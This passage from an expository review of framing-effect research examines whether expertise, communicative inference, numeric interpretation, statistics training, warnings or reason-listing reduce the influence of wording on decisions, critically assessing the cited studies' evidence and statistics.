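The best evidence that expertise can help comes from the conference-fee experiment in *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* (Gächter, Orzen and colleagues, 2007). The researchers helped organize a conference for experimental economists in Nottingham and randomly varied one sentence in the acceptance email. One version mentioned a "discounted conference fee for early registration" until July 10, and the other a "penalty for late registration" after that date. The fee was real, and registering late added $50 in both versions. None of the 120 participants knew they were in an experiment.

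| | Registered early, "discount" | Registered early, "penalty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 67% (of 18) | 93% (of 27) | 26 points |
| Faculty | 88% (of 43) | 81% (of 32) | −7 points |

The penalty wording made the PhD students much more likely to register early. Faculty members who saw it were slightly less likely to do so, but chance could easily explain that difference. Gächter and colleagues published the final version in 2009 with the same conclusion.

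Gächter and colleagues found an effect among students and none among faculty. Their study is better than most because they also tested whether the two effects differed, and the difference was statistically significant. The faculty result has a margin of error of about 17 points, which rules out an effect as large as the students' but not one of 10 points.

The students' result is fragile, though. Six of the 18 students who got the discount email registered late, compared with two of the 27 in the other group. If one more of the 18 had registered early, the p-value would have risen from 0.045 to about 0.10.

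Seniority also combines several differences. Faculty members have more money than students, their departments may be more likely to pay the fee, and they have registered for many more conferences. The email didn't state the size of the discount or penalty, so a student with little experience of conference fees might have imagined a penalty larger than $50, while a professor would have known roughly what the usual difference was. In that case, the students would have been guessing at missing information, as doctors do when they read a relative risk reduction without the starting risk.

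Knowledge of framing probably doesn't explain the result, because PhD students in experimental economics have almost certainly studied framing too, yet it still affected them. Gächter and colleagues instead connect their result to 2003 research by the economist John List, which suggested that experienced market traders are less prone to some decision errors.

The type of framing also matters. Gächter and colleagues classify their experiment as goal framing because both versions encourage the same act. Participants didn't choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, so the finding doesn't contradict the results for accountants and philosophers. A professor could ignore the difference between a discount and a penalty and still gamble more often when a problem describes outcomes as deaths rather than lives saved.

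### Tennis players at three levels

Athletes get faster and clearer feedback on their decisions than almost any other experts. In *The impact of framing effects, competitive state, and time pressure*, Shangguan and Zha (2025) gave written match situations to 120 Chinese tennis players: 40 rated National Level 1, 40 rated Level 2 and 40 unrated university students. In each situation, the player was either leading or trailing and chose between a conservative shot and a risky one. Every player saw both positive and negative wording.

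| | Chose the risky shot when leading: positive, negative | Gap | Chose the risky shot when trailing: positive, negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | 30%, 66% | 36 points | 7%, 84% | 77 points |
| Level 2 | 33%, 43% | 10 points | 20%, 60% | 40 points |
| Level 1 | 7%, 13% | 6 points | 72%, 81% | 9 points |

The Level 1 players hardly responded to the wording. They responded to the score, playing safe when ahead and taking risks when behind. Shangguan and Zha repeated the experiment with 120 new players, half of whom had to answer within a time limit. The Level 1 players' gap between the two wordings was at most 7 points in either direction, with or without the limit. The unrated players still showed large gaps in most conditions.

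At face value, this is the clearest case of experts resisting a frame that sways novices, but there are several reasons to discount it. The negative wording emphasized losses and the positive wording emphasized gains, with terms such as "errors" and "winning". This doesn't guarantee that the two versions were logically equivalent, so some of the effect may be emphasis framing. The Level 1 players were also only 17 or 18 years old on average, and they chose shots at a keyboard, taking about 21 seconds each.

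The reported data also have problems. Each player made about five choices per condition, so an individual's share of risky shots had to be a multiple of 20%. Shangguan and Zha report standard deviations of about 3 percentage points for the first experiment, which are far too small for such data and may be standard errors. For one condition, they write that unrated players took significantly fewer risks than Level 1 players, but their table lists 66% for the unrated players and 13% for Level 1. The Level 2 players' gaps were 10 points when leading and 40 when trailing in the first experiment, but 40 and 5 in the second, although half of the second experiment's players faced the same task with no time limit. The pattern for Level 1 players is probably real because it is fairly steady across both experiments, but the exact sizes are not very reliable.

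An answer that doesn't change with the wording isn't necessarily a good one. Shangguan and Zha didn't measure whether the risky shot was more likely to win the match. As they point out, prospect theory predicts that people who are trailing will see themselves as facing losses and take more risks. The best players may have taken their reference point from the score instead of the wording. If so, they learned to ignore one frame and follow another, though the second at least reflects a fact about the match.

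### What each kind of expertise does

Researchers often treat expertise as a single quantity, but the groups in these studies had different kinds of it.

| Kind of expertise | Who had it | Apparent effect on framing |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical skill | accountants, students with high reflection scores | no reduction |
| Knowledge of the field | doctors judging a drug, accountants judging a business problem, politicians judging a health program | little or no reduction |
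| Knowledge of the bias | philosophers, PhD students in economics | no reduction among philosophers; the economics students still responded to the wording |
| Practice with feedback | tennis players, perhaps senior economists | a large reduction, on weak evidence |

Neither numerical skill nor knowledge of the bias noticeably reduced framing effects on problems like the disease problem. The evidence is strongest for these two, because the samples are large and the comparison groups answered the same questions. The Geneva surveys don't rule out a modest benefit from field knowledge. Roswarski's physicians resisted the framing in the lung cancer problem when they also had life expectancies, which suggests that field knowledge sometimes helps.

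Practice with feedback has the most promising results but has been tested the least rigorously. No study here compared people who had received feedback on a type of decision with otherwise similar people who hadn't. The tennis players differed in talent and training as well as practice, and the economists differed in income and age. Many professionals also get little feedback on their decisions. A tennis player sees within seconds whether a shot went in, but a doctor may never learn whether a patient would have done better on the other drug.

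The results may differ because expertise helps with some of the problems and not others. In the disease problem, the options have the same average outcome, and experts have no patient to examine, precedent to follow or score to consult. The tennis players could use the score, and the senior economists knew that paying $50 less is better whatever the difference is called. Wording also mattered less to judges and doctors who had some other basis for deciding. If so, expertise protects people from framing effects when it gives them an answer, but doesn't make them better at ignoring wording in general.

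The accountants are a partial exception, since a clear difference in averages reduced their inconsistency on the Allais problems but did not remove it. A direct test would be to give professionals and laypeople the same framed problems from the professionals' work, some with a right answer and some with evenly balanced options. If the explanation is correct, the experts should have an advantage only on the problems with a right answer.

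## Is it a mistake to respond to the wording?

Calling a framing effect an error assumes that both descriptions give the reader the same information. Often they don't, because speakers choose their words for reasons that a listener can learn from. This justifies many responses to attribute framing, but it is a weaker defense of responses to the disease problem and similar tasks, which supply much of the evidence on experts.

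### What a choice of words conveys

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that people are not necessarily irrational when they respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions. They proposed a stricter standard, information equivalence, which two descriptions meet only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. When a listener can infer something relevant, the choice leaks information.

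A glass filled halfway is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore sensibly guess that the glass has lost water.

In *Framing effects and rationality*, a later book chapter, Sher and McKenzie respond to the objection that if two descriptions imply each other, anything that follows from one must also follow from the other. They argue that listeners always learn which description the speaker chose as well as the fact itself, so "the doctor said 90% survive" is not equivalent to "the doctor said 10% die".

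Suppose a heart patient asks about an operation, and the doctor answers that 90% of patients are alive five years later. The patient also needs to know the prospects without the operation, which the answer leaves out. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, argues that the patient can reasonably treat the wording as a clue. If doctors tend to mention survival when an operation beats the alternative, mentioning it is a tacit recommendation. Some doctors may prefer to hint, because they fear a lawsuit if explicit advice turns out badly or because they have only a gut feeling.

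### Speakers and listeners in the laboratory

Sher and McKenzie tested whether people choose frames this way. In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice toward the rarer color. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they expected.

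Speakers' wording also reveals what they approve of. An older experiment had found that people gave a research team more money after reading that 30 of its last 50 projects succeeded than after reading that 20 of the 50 failed. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe such a team to a manager. Some had read that the team was brilliant and others that it was hopeless, but the success rate was the same. Participants were much more likely to describe the brilliant team's record in terms of successes. A manager who gives more money on hearing about successes may therefore be responding to real information about the speaker's opinion of the team.

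To study listeners, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then set down either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Questionnaires showed that participants hadn't guessed the study's purpose, so they probably weren't trying to please the experimenters.

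None of this shows that such inferences cause framing effects. The best evidence that they can comes from two experiments by Leong and colleagues (2017), summarized in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025). In the first, people rated a basketball player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%". Another group read one of these descriptions and estimated the record of a typical player. Those who read "made" tended to guess a worse record. A final group saw the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, next to one person's estimate of the typical record. They rated him more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The inference was enough to reproduce the effect, even though this group saw no one-sided description of the player.

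The second experiment is more relevant to experts. People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. But they responded to the framing of a medical treatment as strongly as everyone else. If Leong and colleagues are right, knowledge of a field reduces the effect of attribute framing when it supplies the comparison that other people have to guess from the wording, but it doesn't make anyone better at ignoring wording in other fields.

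These experiments support the direction of the inference, but they don't show that people draw an inference of the right size. Sher and McKenzie claim only that the leaked information justifies the general pattern of attribute framing effects. A patient who hears "90% survive" might be right to become slightly more hopeful, but could still become far too hopeful.

In a framing experiment, the wording conveys no information because the researchers assign it at random, but participants don't know that. McKenzie and colleagues compare the situation to a visual illusion, in which people misread a flat drawing because they apply habits that help them judge distance in a room. A response that is wrong in the laboratory can still serve people well outside it. To test this defense, researchers could tell half the participants that a coin toss had chosen the wording. If people respond to wording only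 because they take it as a signal, the effect should disappear among those participants.

### An invented example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the amount by which a listener should respond. Suppose that half of all treatments are good and half are poor, and that a cooperative speaker uses survival wording for 70% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones. These figures are invented. Out of 100 treatments, the speaker uses survival wording for 35 good ones and 20 poor ones. A listener who hears survival wording should therefore raise the probability that the treatment is good from 50% to

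35 / (35 + 20) ≈ 64%

Hearing mortality wording should lower it to 15 / (15 + 30) ≈ 33%. Neither change is a mistake, although the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

The calculation gives a different answer for a speaker with different habits:

| Speaker (invented) | Uses survival wording for good treatments | Uses it for poor treatments | Correct belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
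| Cooperative | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Always uses it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Uses it to rescue weak cases | 60% | 90% | 40% |

The wording is informative only if the speaker uses it at different rates for good and poor treatments. Gigerenzer reports that in hypothetical experiments 80% to 94% of participants chose the survival frame when the alternative had a lower survival rate. How strong a signal this is depends on how many chose the same frame when the alternative had a higher survival rate, and he says only that fewer did. In the die experiment both rates are known. Speakers used the black wording 83% of the time when the die had only one black side and 36% of the time when it had more. A listener who starts at 50% and hears that the die "came up black three out of six times" should therefore put the chance that it had only one black side at about 70%, which is 83 / (83 + 36).

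Whether it is a mistake to respond to the wording also depends on what the listener already knows. If survival wording signals only that a treatment is better than the usual alternative, a doctor who already knows how the two compare learns nothing from the wording and shouldn't respond to it.

### Speakers who choose words for effect

The inference is sound only if the speaker's choice of words depends on the facts. Suppose a listener assumes that every speaker is cooperative, but hears from one who always uses survival wording. The listener will believe that each treatment has a 64% chance of being good, when the correct figure is 50%. If half of all speakers are cooperative, half always use survival wording, and the listener can't tell them apart, the correct figure is about 55%.

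An expert might be especially easy to mislead in this way, because experience teaches people how the speakers they know use words, and a new speaker may use them differently. A physician who has spent years among candid colleagues may have learned, correctly, that they talk about deaths when they are worried and about survivors when they aren't. Making the same inference will mislead the physician when a sales leaflet quotes a survival rate to sell the drug. No study described here tests this directly, but it follows from the theory.

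People can choose a frame to persuade. Sher and McKenzie gave participants full descriptions of the programs in the disease problem and asked them to persuade someone to choose one. Participants were more likely to use the "saved" wording, which favors the sure option, when promoting that option than when promoting the gamble. Sher and McKenzie caution that the task was artificial and that people may choose words differently in ordinary conversation. Still, the result suggests that people who want to persuade can find effective wording without special training.

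Gigerenzer accepts that framing can lead patients to consent to unnecessary treatment, but replies that numbers, pictures and gestures can do the same. That is true, but the quality of the patient's decision then depends on the doctor's motives, which the patient often can't check. Anyone defending a response to wording therefore has to consider who chose the words, which few framing studies examine.

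### Does "200 people will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

Another defense is that readers interpret the numbers themselves differently. In ordinary speech, a number often sets a minimum. If a shopkeeper asks whether you have $20 and you have $30, you can truthfully say yes. Linguists disagree about whether "at least" or "exactly" is the basic meaning. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, applies this idea to the disease problem and summarizes experiments he published in 2014.

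If "200 people will be saved" means "at least 200", the sure option could save anywhere from 200 to 600 people. A reader who treats every number in that range as equally likely will expect it to save 400, twice the gamble's average. If "400 people will die" means "at least 400", the sure option saves at most 200 people, and the same reader will expect it to save 100, half the gamble's average. That reader would then be right to take the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

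Mandel asked participants how they had read the number in the sure option of a similar problem, about 600 people in a war zone:

| Description of the sure option | "At least" | "Exactly" | "At most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with one number | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Complete, with both numbers | 24% | 59% | 17% |

Only the people who read the number as a minimum showed a framing effect. When the text described both options completely, there was no effect.

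This is suggestive, but the experiment was small. According to Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, it had 147 participants, whom Mandel split among three versions of the descriptions. If the groups were equal in size, only about 15 people who saw the standard wording read it as exact, far too few to show that exact readers resist framing. Mandel also asked participants how they had read the wording immediately after they made their choice. Yeo credits Chick and colleagues with the objection that people who have just chosen to save 200 people for certain may say they read the number as "at least 200" to make their choice look better.

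In another of Mandel's experiments, adding the word "exactly" cut the framing gap from 32 points (58% against 26%) to 16 (59% against 43%). With about 38 people in each group, that fall could easily be due to chance. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also uses the word when he runs the problem in class. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

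Later tests mostly agree with Simmons and Nelson. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) found framing effects when the sure option contained "exactly". The effect remained even when they trained participants to fill in whatever an incomplete description left out, so that 200 saved meant 400 dead. In *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, Claus and Walch (2024) tested 52 students in Germany, using the German word for "exactly". Each student saw both frames, with other tasks in between. In the gain frame, 51.9% chose the sure option, compared with 34.6% in the loss frame. The effect was larger for attribute framing. Of the same students, 92.3% approved funding for a team described as having exactly 30 successes in 50 projects, and 65.4% approved it when the team was described as having exactly 20 failures.

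Claus and Walch also describe an earlier experiment in which Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about what the number meant. Most participants (79%) said they had read the number as exact, and these participants also showed a framing effect. That undermines Mandel's strongest evidence, the link between the "at least" reading and the effect.

Claus and Walch's next experiment is even harder to explain by numerical range. They compared the German equivalents of "at most" and "up to". "At most 200 people will be saved" and "up to 200 people will be saved" allow the same outcomes. With "up to", the usual framing effect appeared. With "at most", it reversed, and more people chose the sure option in the loss frame than in the gain frame. "At most 200 saved" sounds disappointing and "up to 200 saved" sounds hopeful, which suggests that people respond to the tone of a description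 as well as to the range of numbers. A defender of information leakage could reply that the tone itself signals the speaker's opinion.

The "at least" reading isn't a sign of poor reasoning, though. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, ran three experiments with 902, 431 and 755 people. Participants read an intelligence analyst's forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians were likely (or unlikely) to survive (or die), then estimated the exact number. The estimates shifted as expected if people read "half" as "at least half". For example, if at least half are unlikely to survive, the best guess is that fewer than 500 will. In two of the three experiments, people who gave such estimates scored higher on numeracy. Experts who read forecasts may therefore be as likely as anyone to take a number as a minimum, and an analyst who means "exactly half" or "about half" should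 write that.

This doesn't show that people read every number this way. Readers of the disease problem are told to assume that the figures are exact scientific estimates, while a forecast of "half" comes with no such instruction. McKenzie and colleagues, who sympathize with the defense, also consider this reading implausible for gambles with money.

### Matching the descriptions

A description can give an exact number and still be incomplete. Kühberger points out that the standard disease problem describes the gamble completely but gives only half of the sure option's outcome. The gain frame mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the 400 who will die, and the loss frame does the reverse. The two frames therefore differ in what they mention as well as in how they describe it. Several small studies had found that the framing effect disappears when the descriptions are complete.

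In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this with 906 people online and 521 students. They wrote 18 descriptions of the choice, nine in each frame. For each option, a description mentioned the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both. Pairing the nine gain versions with the nine loss versions gives 81 possible framing effects. Depending on the pair, the effect grew, vanished or reversed. But a considerable effect remained across the whole set, in which both frames mentioned the same things equally often. They also found an effect when they described both options completely, although only 97 people saw those versions.

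DeKay therefore assigned many more people to the complete descriptions in his 2026 replication:

| Description | Gambled, gain frame | Gambled, loss frame | Framing gap | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | 24 points | 118 |
| Complete for both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 10 points | 477 |

The ten-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two rows are comparable, incomplete descriptions account for somewhat more than half of the usual effect, and the rest persists when readers have all the numbers for both options.

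The 14-point drop can't all be attributed to the "at least" reading, because fuzzy-trace theory, in which people choose by gist, also predicts a smaller effect with complete descriptions. DeKay also notes that the simplest versions of Mandel's account make the same predictions as a theory based on how positive each description sounds. To explain the remaining ten points, he suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". A model based on this assumption fitted his data well, but he hadn't specified it in advance.

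Yeo draws an ethical conclusion that doesn't depend on how common the "at least" reading is. A doctor who says only that 10 out of 100 patients die may lead some patients to think that more than 10 could die. If a patient takes "at least 10" to mean that every number from 10 to 100 is equally likely, the expected number of deaths is 55. The same misreading of "90 survive" gives 5 expected deaths, so the mortality wording can mislead much more. Yeo argues that it is presumptively wrong for a doctor to knowingly steer patients with one of these numbers, since the doctor could simply add the word "exactly".

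### When neither option is better

McKenzie and colleagues defend responding to the wording without assuming that it conveys hidden information. Under description invariance, switching between options when the wording changes is a mistake only if one option is better for the person choosing. Expected utility theory guarantees that one is better, apart from exact ties, because it assumes complete preferences, meaning that a person either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Real preferences are vaguer. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price.

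If someone is exactly indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one should settle the choice. But a person can also lack a preference without being exactly indifferent. A health official who can't choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600 probably still couldn't choose if the sure option saved 201. If the official's values don't favor either program, switching between them when the description changes doesn't make either choice wrong.

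This seems right for a single decision, but inconsistent choices can do harm in combination. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a version of Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles in which most people chose a combination that was $10 worse than another available combination, whatever happened. They doubt that such cases are common outside the laboratory. A fund manager or hospital administrator who makes many related choices has more reason to worry than someone who makes one. And if the official's values don't determine the choice, whoever writes the briefing can determine it through the choice of wording.

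Tversky and Kahneman defended invariance against doubters by saying, without giving figures, that respondents who saw their conflicting answers wished to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Frisch, who asked people who had shown the effect on the disease problem whether both versions should get the same answer. In one experiment 69% said they should, and in the other only 47% did.

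McKenzie and colleagues then gave people arguments for and against invariance. In one experiment, just over half of participants thought a patient would do well to be influenced by whether the doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick", and the arguments made no significant difference. In another, which used a modified disease problem, 71% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame. On average, participants rated it slightly reasonable to answer the two versions differently, and the arguments again changed little.

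These answers are evidence against the claim that everyone regrets a framing effect, but they don't prove that the effect is rational, because people can endorse irrational choices. The disease-problem result also comes only from the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that another research team, using a different approach, got rather different results.

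### Which expert findings the defense explains

Information leakage is a plausible explanation for the result of the economists' conference fee study. The PhD students may have guessed the size of the unstated charge from the word "penalty", though nobody asked them what they had inferred. Faculty members, like the basketball fans, didn't need to make that inference.

It might also explain part of the response to relative risk reductions. A doctor who reads that a drug cut mortality by a third, but isn't told the starting risk, may assume that the writer considered the benefit important. That assumption is unsafe here, because drug companies and journal authors have an obvious motive to choose the more impressive figure.

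The Geneva survey is harder to explain. The doctors saw figures for both drugs, so they didn't have to guess the comparison from the wording. More of them preferred the new drug after reading about mortality than after reading about survival, although survival wording should also have helped it if favorable words signal approval. The simpler explanation is that the same difference looks larger next to small numbers, but the doctors may instead have taken the mention of deaths as a sign that deaths mattered more than digestive side effects.

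The 1982 lung cancer study raises a similar problem. Gigerenzer's heart patient hears about one operation, but the physicians read about both surgery and radiation in the same wording. If the survival wording carried a tacit recommendation, it would have to favor surgery even though it described both treatments. Participants who misread the cumulative deaths misunderstood the figures, which is different from drawing a sound inference from the speaker's choice of frame.

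McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established the leakage account for risky choices in general. The best hint comes from an experiment in which Sher and McKenzie asked people which program they preferred and then had them describe both to a committee. Among those who preferred the sure option, 81% described the sure option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most participants described the gamble by its good and bad outcomes together, which the standard problem never does. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a listener should infer when both options are described in the same frame.

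The bankruptcy judges may have read the numbers as meaning "at least", but the accountants are unlikely to have done so, because they were told that every number was exact. That reading probably does not explain most of the philosophers' 47-point gap either, since completing the descriptions reduced the framing gap by only about 14 points in DeKay's sample.

The accountants and philosophers chose between options with the same average outcome, and their best defense is that their preferences were incomplete. But the accountants reported somewhat stronger preferences than the students did, which is surprising if they were torn. If their values did leave the choice open, many of them seem to have been unaware of it.

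## Do training, deliberation and accountability reduce the effect?

The evidence that people are less affected by wording after taking a statistics course, listing pros and cons, or being told they will have to explain their decision is weaker than many researchers have assumed. Extra thought mostly helps people who have seen both descriptions of a problem. People who have seen only one are usually still influenced by its wording, though the effect seems to shrink when they first consider the reasons for the option that the wording makes less attractive. Almost all of the experiments used students or members of the public, so it is uncertain how well any remedy works for experienced professionals.

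### Teaching statistics to young doctors

The closest study to a training trial with professionals took place at two medical schools in Argentina. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020) gave a questionnaire to second-year medical students and second-year residents before and after compulsory statistics courses, which lasted a semester for the students and two months for the residents. The courses covered probability, sampling and effect size, and the teachers didn't mention the questionnaire. Seventy-nine of the 95 students invited and 93 of the 100 residents invited gave complete answers.

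Everyone answered both versions of a disease problem. Before the course, 52 of the 79 students chose the sure option in the gain frame and 43 chose it in the loss frame, a gap of 11 percentage points. After the course, the sure option was 4 points more popular in the loss frame. The residents' gap fell from 17 points to 11.

The other questions asked for ratings on a six-point scale, and about half of each group saw each version. These are the effects in Cohen's d:

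| Difference between the versions | Students: before, after | Residents: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| A drug's effect in positive or negative terms (attribute framing) | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.71, 1.03 |
| Benefits of a diet or costs of not following it (goal framing) | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.69, 0.35 |
| A vaccine's results as probabilities or raw numbers | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.03, 0.36 |
| The same difference between small or large numbers | 0.87, 0.70 | 0.98, 0.62 |
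| A vaccine that reduces a risk or seems to eliminate it | 0.66, 0.55 | 0.28, 0.00 |
| Cancer treatments with non-equivalent options | 0.01, 0.29 | 0.04, 0.21 |

Borracci and colleagues conclude that training partly reduces framing effects, but their figures only weakly support this. Averaged over the six questions, the effect fell from 0.49 to 0.42 among students and from 0.46 to 0.43 among residents. Attribute framing, the clearest case of equivalent wording in the table, had a stronger effect among residents after training, although chance could explain an increase of that size.

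The statistical tests don't show whether the course reduced the framing effect either. For the disease problem, Borracci and colleagues tested whether the answers in each frame differed from an even split, not whether the gap between the frames shrank. The students' gap fell by 15 points, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points if their answers were independent. The residents' published odds ratio barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.64, but the published counts give 1.97 before the course, so there may have been a small improvement that the paper doesn't report.

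The students improved most on a question about births in a large and a small hospital, which tests whether people know that small samples vary more. The share who answered correctly rose from 22% to 61%, compared with 16% to 26% among residents. This question involves no change of wording, and the course taught the answer directly. The students learned some statistics, but there is little sign that the course changed how they responded to wording.

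The written answers also count against the idea that calculation was what helped. Participants could write that the two programs in the disease problem were equivalent, as they are on average. If the courses had led people to work out the averages, more of them should have given this answer. Among residents reading the loss frame, the share giving it fell from 13% to 5%.

The study had no control group, so even a larger improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice rather than from the course. People who see a problem again may remember their answer, or notice for the first time that two versions match. Medical students also learn many other things in a semester. Because the questionnaires were anonymous, Borracci and colleagues couldn't compare each person's first and second answers. They acknowledge these weaknesses, and that the students' longer course may have given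 them an advantage over the residents.

The experiment also can't show whether any benefit would carry over to new problems or last, because the second questionnaire was the same as the first and there was no later follow-up. A better trial would randomly assign residents to a course on probability or on an unrelated subject, and test them months later on decisions they hadn't seen.

### Warnings

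A simpler form of training is to tell people about the bias. McNeil and colleagues hoped that awareness of their lung cancer results would help physicians and patients make less biased decisions. But the wording affected the philosophers who had already heard of framing effects as much as it affected their colleagues, which gives little reason to expect awareness to help.

A direct warning also failed to prevent hindsight bias, a related tendency to overestimate how well one would have predicted an answer one already knows. Woodhead describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants difficult questions with the correct answers circled and asked them to respond as if they hadn't seen the answers. He described the bias to some of them and asked them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

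Warnings may work better against framing effects than against the bias that comes from already knowing an answer, because a person could rewrite "10% die" as "90% survive" in a few seconds but can't easily forget the answer. A warning that told readers to rewrite the figure this way would be more promising than one that only described the bias.

### Listing reasons before choosing

Asking people to give reasons has worked better than warning them, at least for hindsight bias. Woodhead describes a 1988 experiment in which neuropsychologists read a short case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who learned the correct diagnosis exaggerated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Another group that also learned it, but first had to write one reason in support of each diagnosis, did not show the bias. The result is encouraging because the participants were professionals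 working on a task from their own field, but the experiment didn't test framing.

Almashat and colleagues tested a similar remedy for framing effects. They gave 102 undergraduates three versions of the lung cancer decision and asked some of them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Students who made no list showed a framing effect in two of the three versions, but those who made one showed no effect in those two. Almashat and colleagues concluded that this simple step might help real patients.

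That conclusion relies on a contrast between a significant effect and a nonsignificant one, in small groups. If the students were split evenly, about 25 saw each combination of wording and task. With groups of that size, a framing effect would have to reach about 27 points to be significant, so the usual effect of 22 points could have persisted undetected.

Woodhead's experiment, which used much the same method in the same laboratory, shows how much this matters. She had a comparison group fill in a questionnaire about stress, dental care or fitness, so that both groups spent similar time and effort before choosing. These were the gaps in the share who chose surgery:

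| Participants and format | Gap without the list | Gap with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults, cumulative figures | 38 points | 22 points |
| Younger adults, interval figures | 38 points | 17 points |
| Younger adults, life expectancy | 6 points | 18 points |
| Older adults, cumulative figures | about 0 | 45 points |
| Older adults, interval figures | 43 points | 40 points |
| Older adults, life expectancy | 23 points | 17 points |

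Woodhead concluded that the procedure failed for older adults but worked for younger adults, because their gaps of 22 and 17 points were not statistically significant. But gaps that large are close to the usual effect of framing. Averaged over all six rows, the gap was about 25 points without the list and 26 with it. The groups were so small that the individual rows are very unreliable, but together they give no reason to think the list helped.

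Woodhead also scored how many of the reasons on each list came from the information in the scenario. The score didn't predict who showed the effect. However, she counted people as showing the effect if they changed treatments between formats, and someone could do that for good reasons, so this result is hard to interpret.

### Thinking harder about a single description

Before 2003, many researchers accepted that thinking more reduces framing effects. The evidence consisted of a few experiments with one or two problems each. In one, from 1996, Smith and Levin divided participants by need for cognition, which measures how much people enjoy and seek out effortful thinking. (Unlike the cognitive reflection test, it measures inclination.) Only the low scorers showed a framing effect, although the high scorers' answers also leaned in the predicted direction.

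LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave up to seven problems to 365 Princeton undergraduates, each of whom saw one version of each problem. Half of the students had to write a brief rationale for every choice. All seven problems produced framing effects, although the versions of some problems were not strictly equivalent. In the disease problem, 28% gambled in the gain frame and 68% in the loss frame. In the lung cancer problem, 27% chose radiation after reading survival figures and 51% after reading mortality figures.

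Neither need for cognition nor writing a rationale reduced these effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 interactions among frame, rationale and need for cognition, and only one was statistically significant. It was in the lung cancer problem, where the students who wrote a rationale showed a framing effect and the others didn't. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 28 tests, so this isn't good evidence that writing a rationale increases framing effects.

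Across all seven problems, the experiment found no consistent benefit from giving a rationale. The results for any single problem are less conclusive. Only 234 students answered the disease problem, so the comparison of its framing gaps with and without a rationale has a margin of error of more than 20 points. LeBoeuf and Shafir also calculated how often each student's answers went in the direction the frame predicted. The average was 63%, compared with 50% if wording had no influence, and students' individual rates had almost no correlation with need for cognition (0.02).

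A second experiment by LeBoeuf and Shafir helps explain why other researchers had found that thoughtful people are less affected by framing. They gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. Of the students with a high need for cognition, 79% chose the same program both times, compared with 65% of those with a low need for cognition. But the wording of the first version they saw affected both groups about equally. The more thoughtful students were better at recognizing the second version as the same problem and matching their earlier answer, even though the first frame may have determined that answer.

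This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. A reader who sees only one description has no inconsistency to notice, and may just think of more reasons for the choice the wording already favors.

Discussing a decision with someone else does not reliably reduce the framing effect. In his 1998 meta-analysis, Kühberger found that groups are often less susceptible than individuals, but exceptions include the older pairs in Stoner's lung cancer experiment.

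### Changing which reasons come first

Query theory, which psychologists introduced in 2007, proposes that people evaluate options by asking themselves a series of questions and recalling answers from memory. Someone facing the disease problem might first ask why the sure option is good, and then why the gamble is good. Recalling answers to the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second. People therefore tend to recall more reasons for the option they consider first, and usually choose it.

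The wording matters because it influences which option people consider reasons for first. They start with the merits of the sure option when it is attractively described as "200 people will be saved", but with the case for gambling when the sure option is made repellent by the wording "400 people will die". If this is right, the frame has already shaped the arguments before people weigh them, and asking for more arguments won't necessarily help.

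*Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes et al., 2020) tested the theory on online volunteers. In the first experiment, 170 people typed their thoughts about a version of the disease problem before choosing, then marked each thought as favoring one program or the other. People in the gain frame listed an average of 1.2 more thoughts for the sure option than for the gamble, compared with 0.4 more in the loss frame. They also tended to list their arguments for the sure option earlier. In the gain frame, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss frame.

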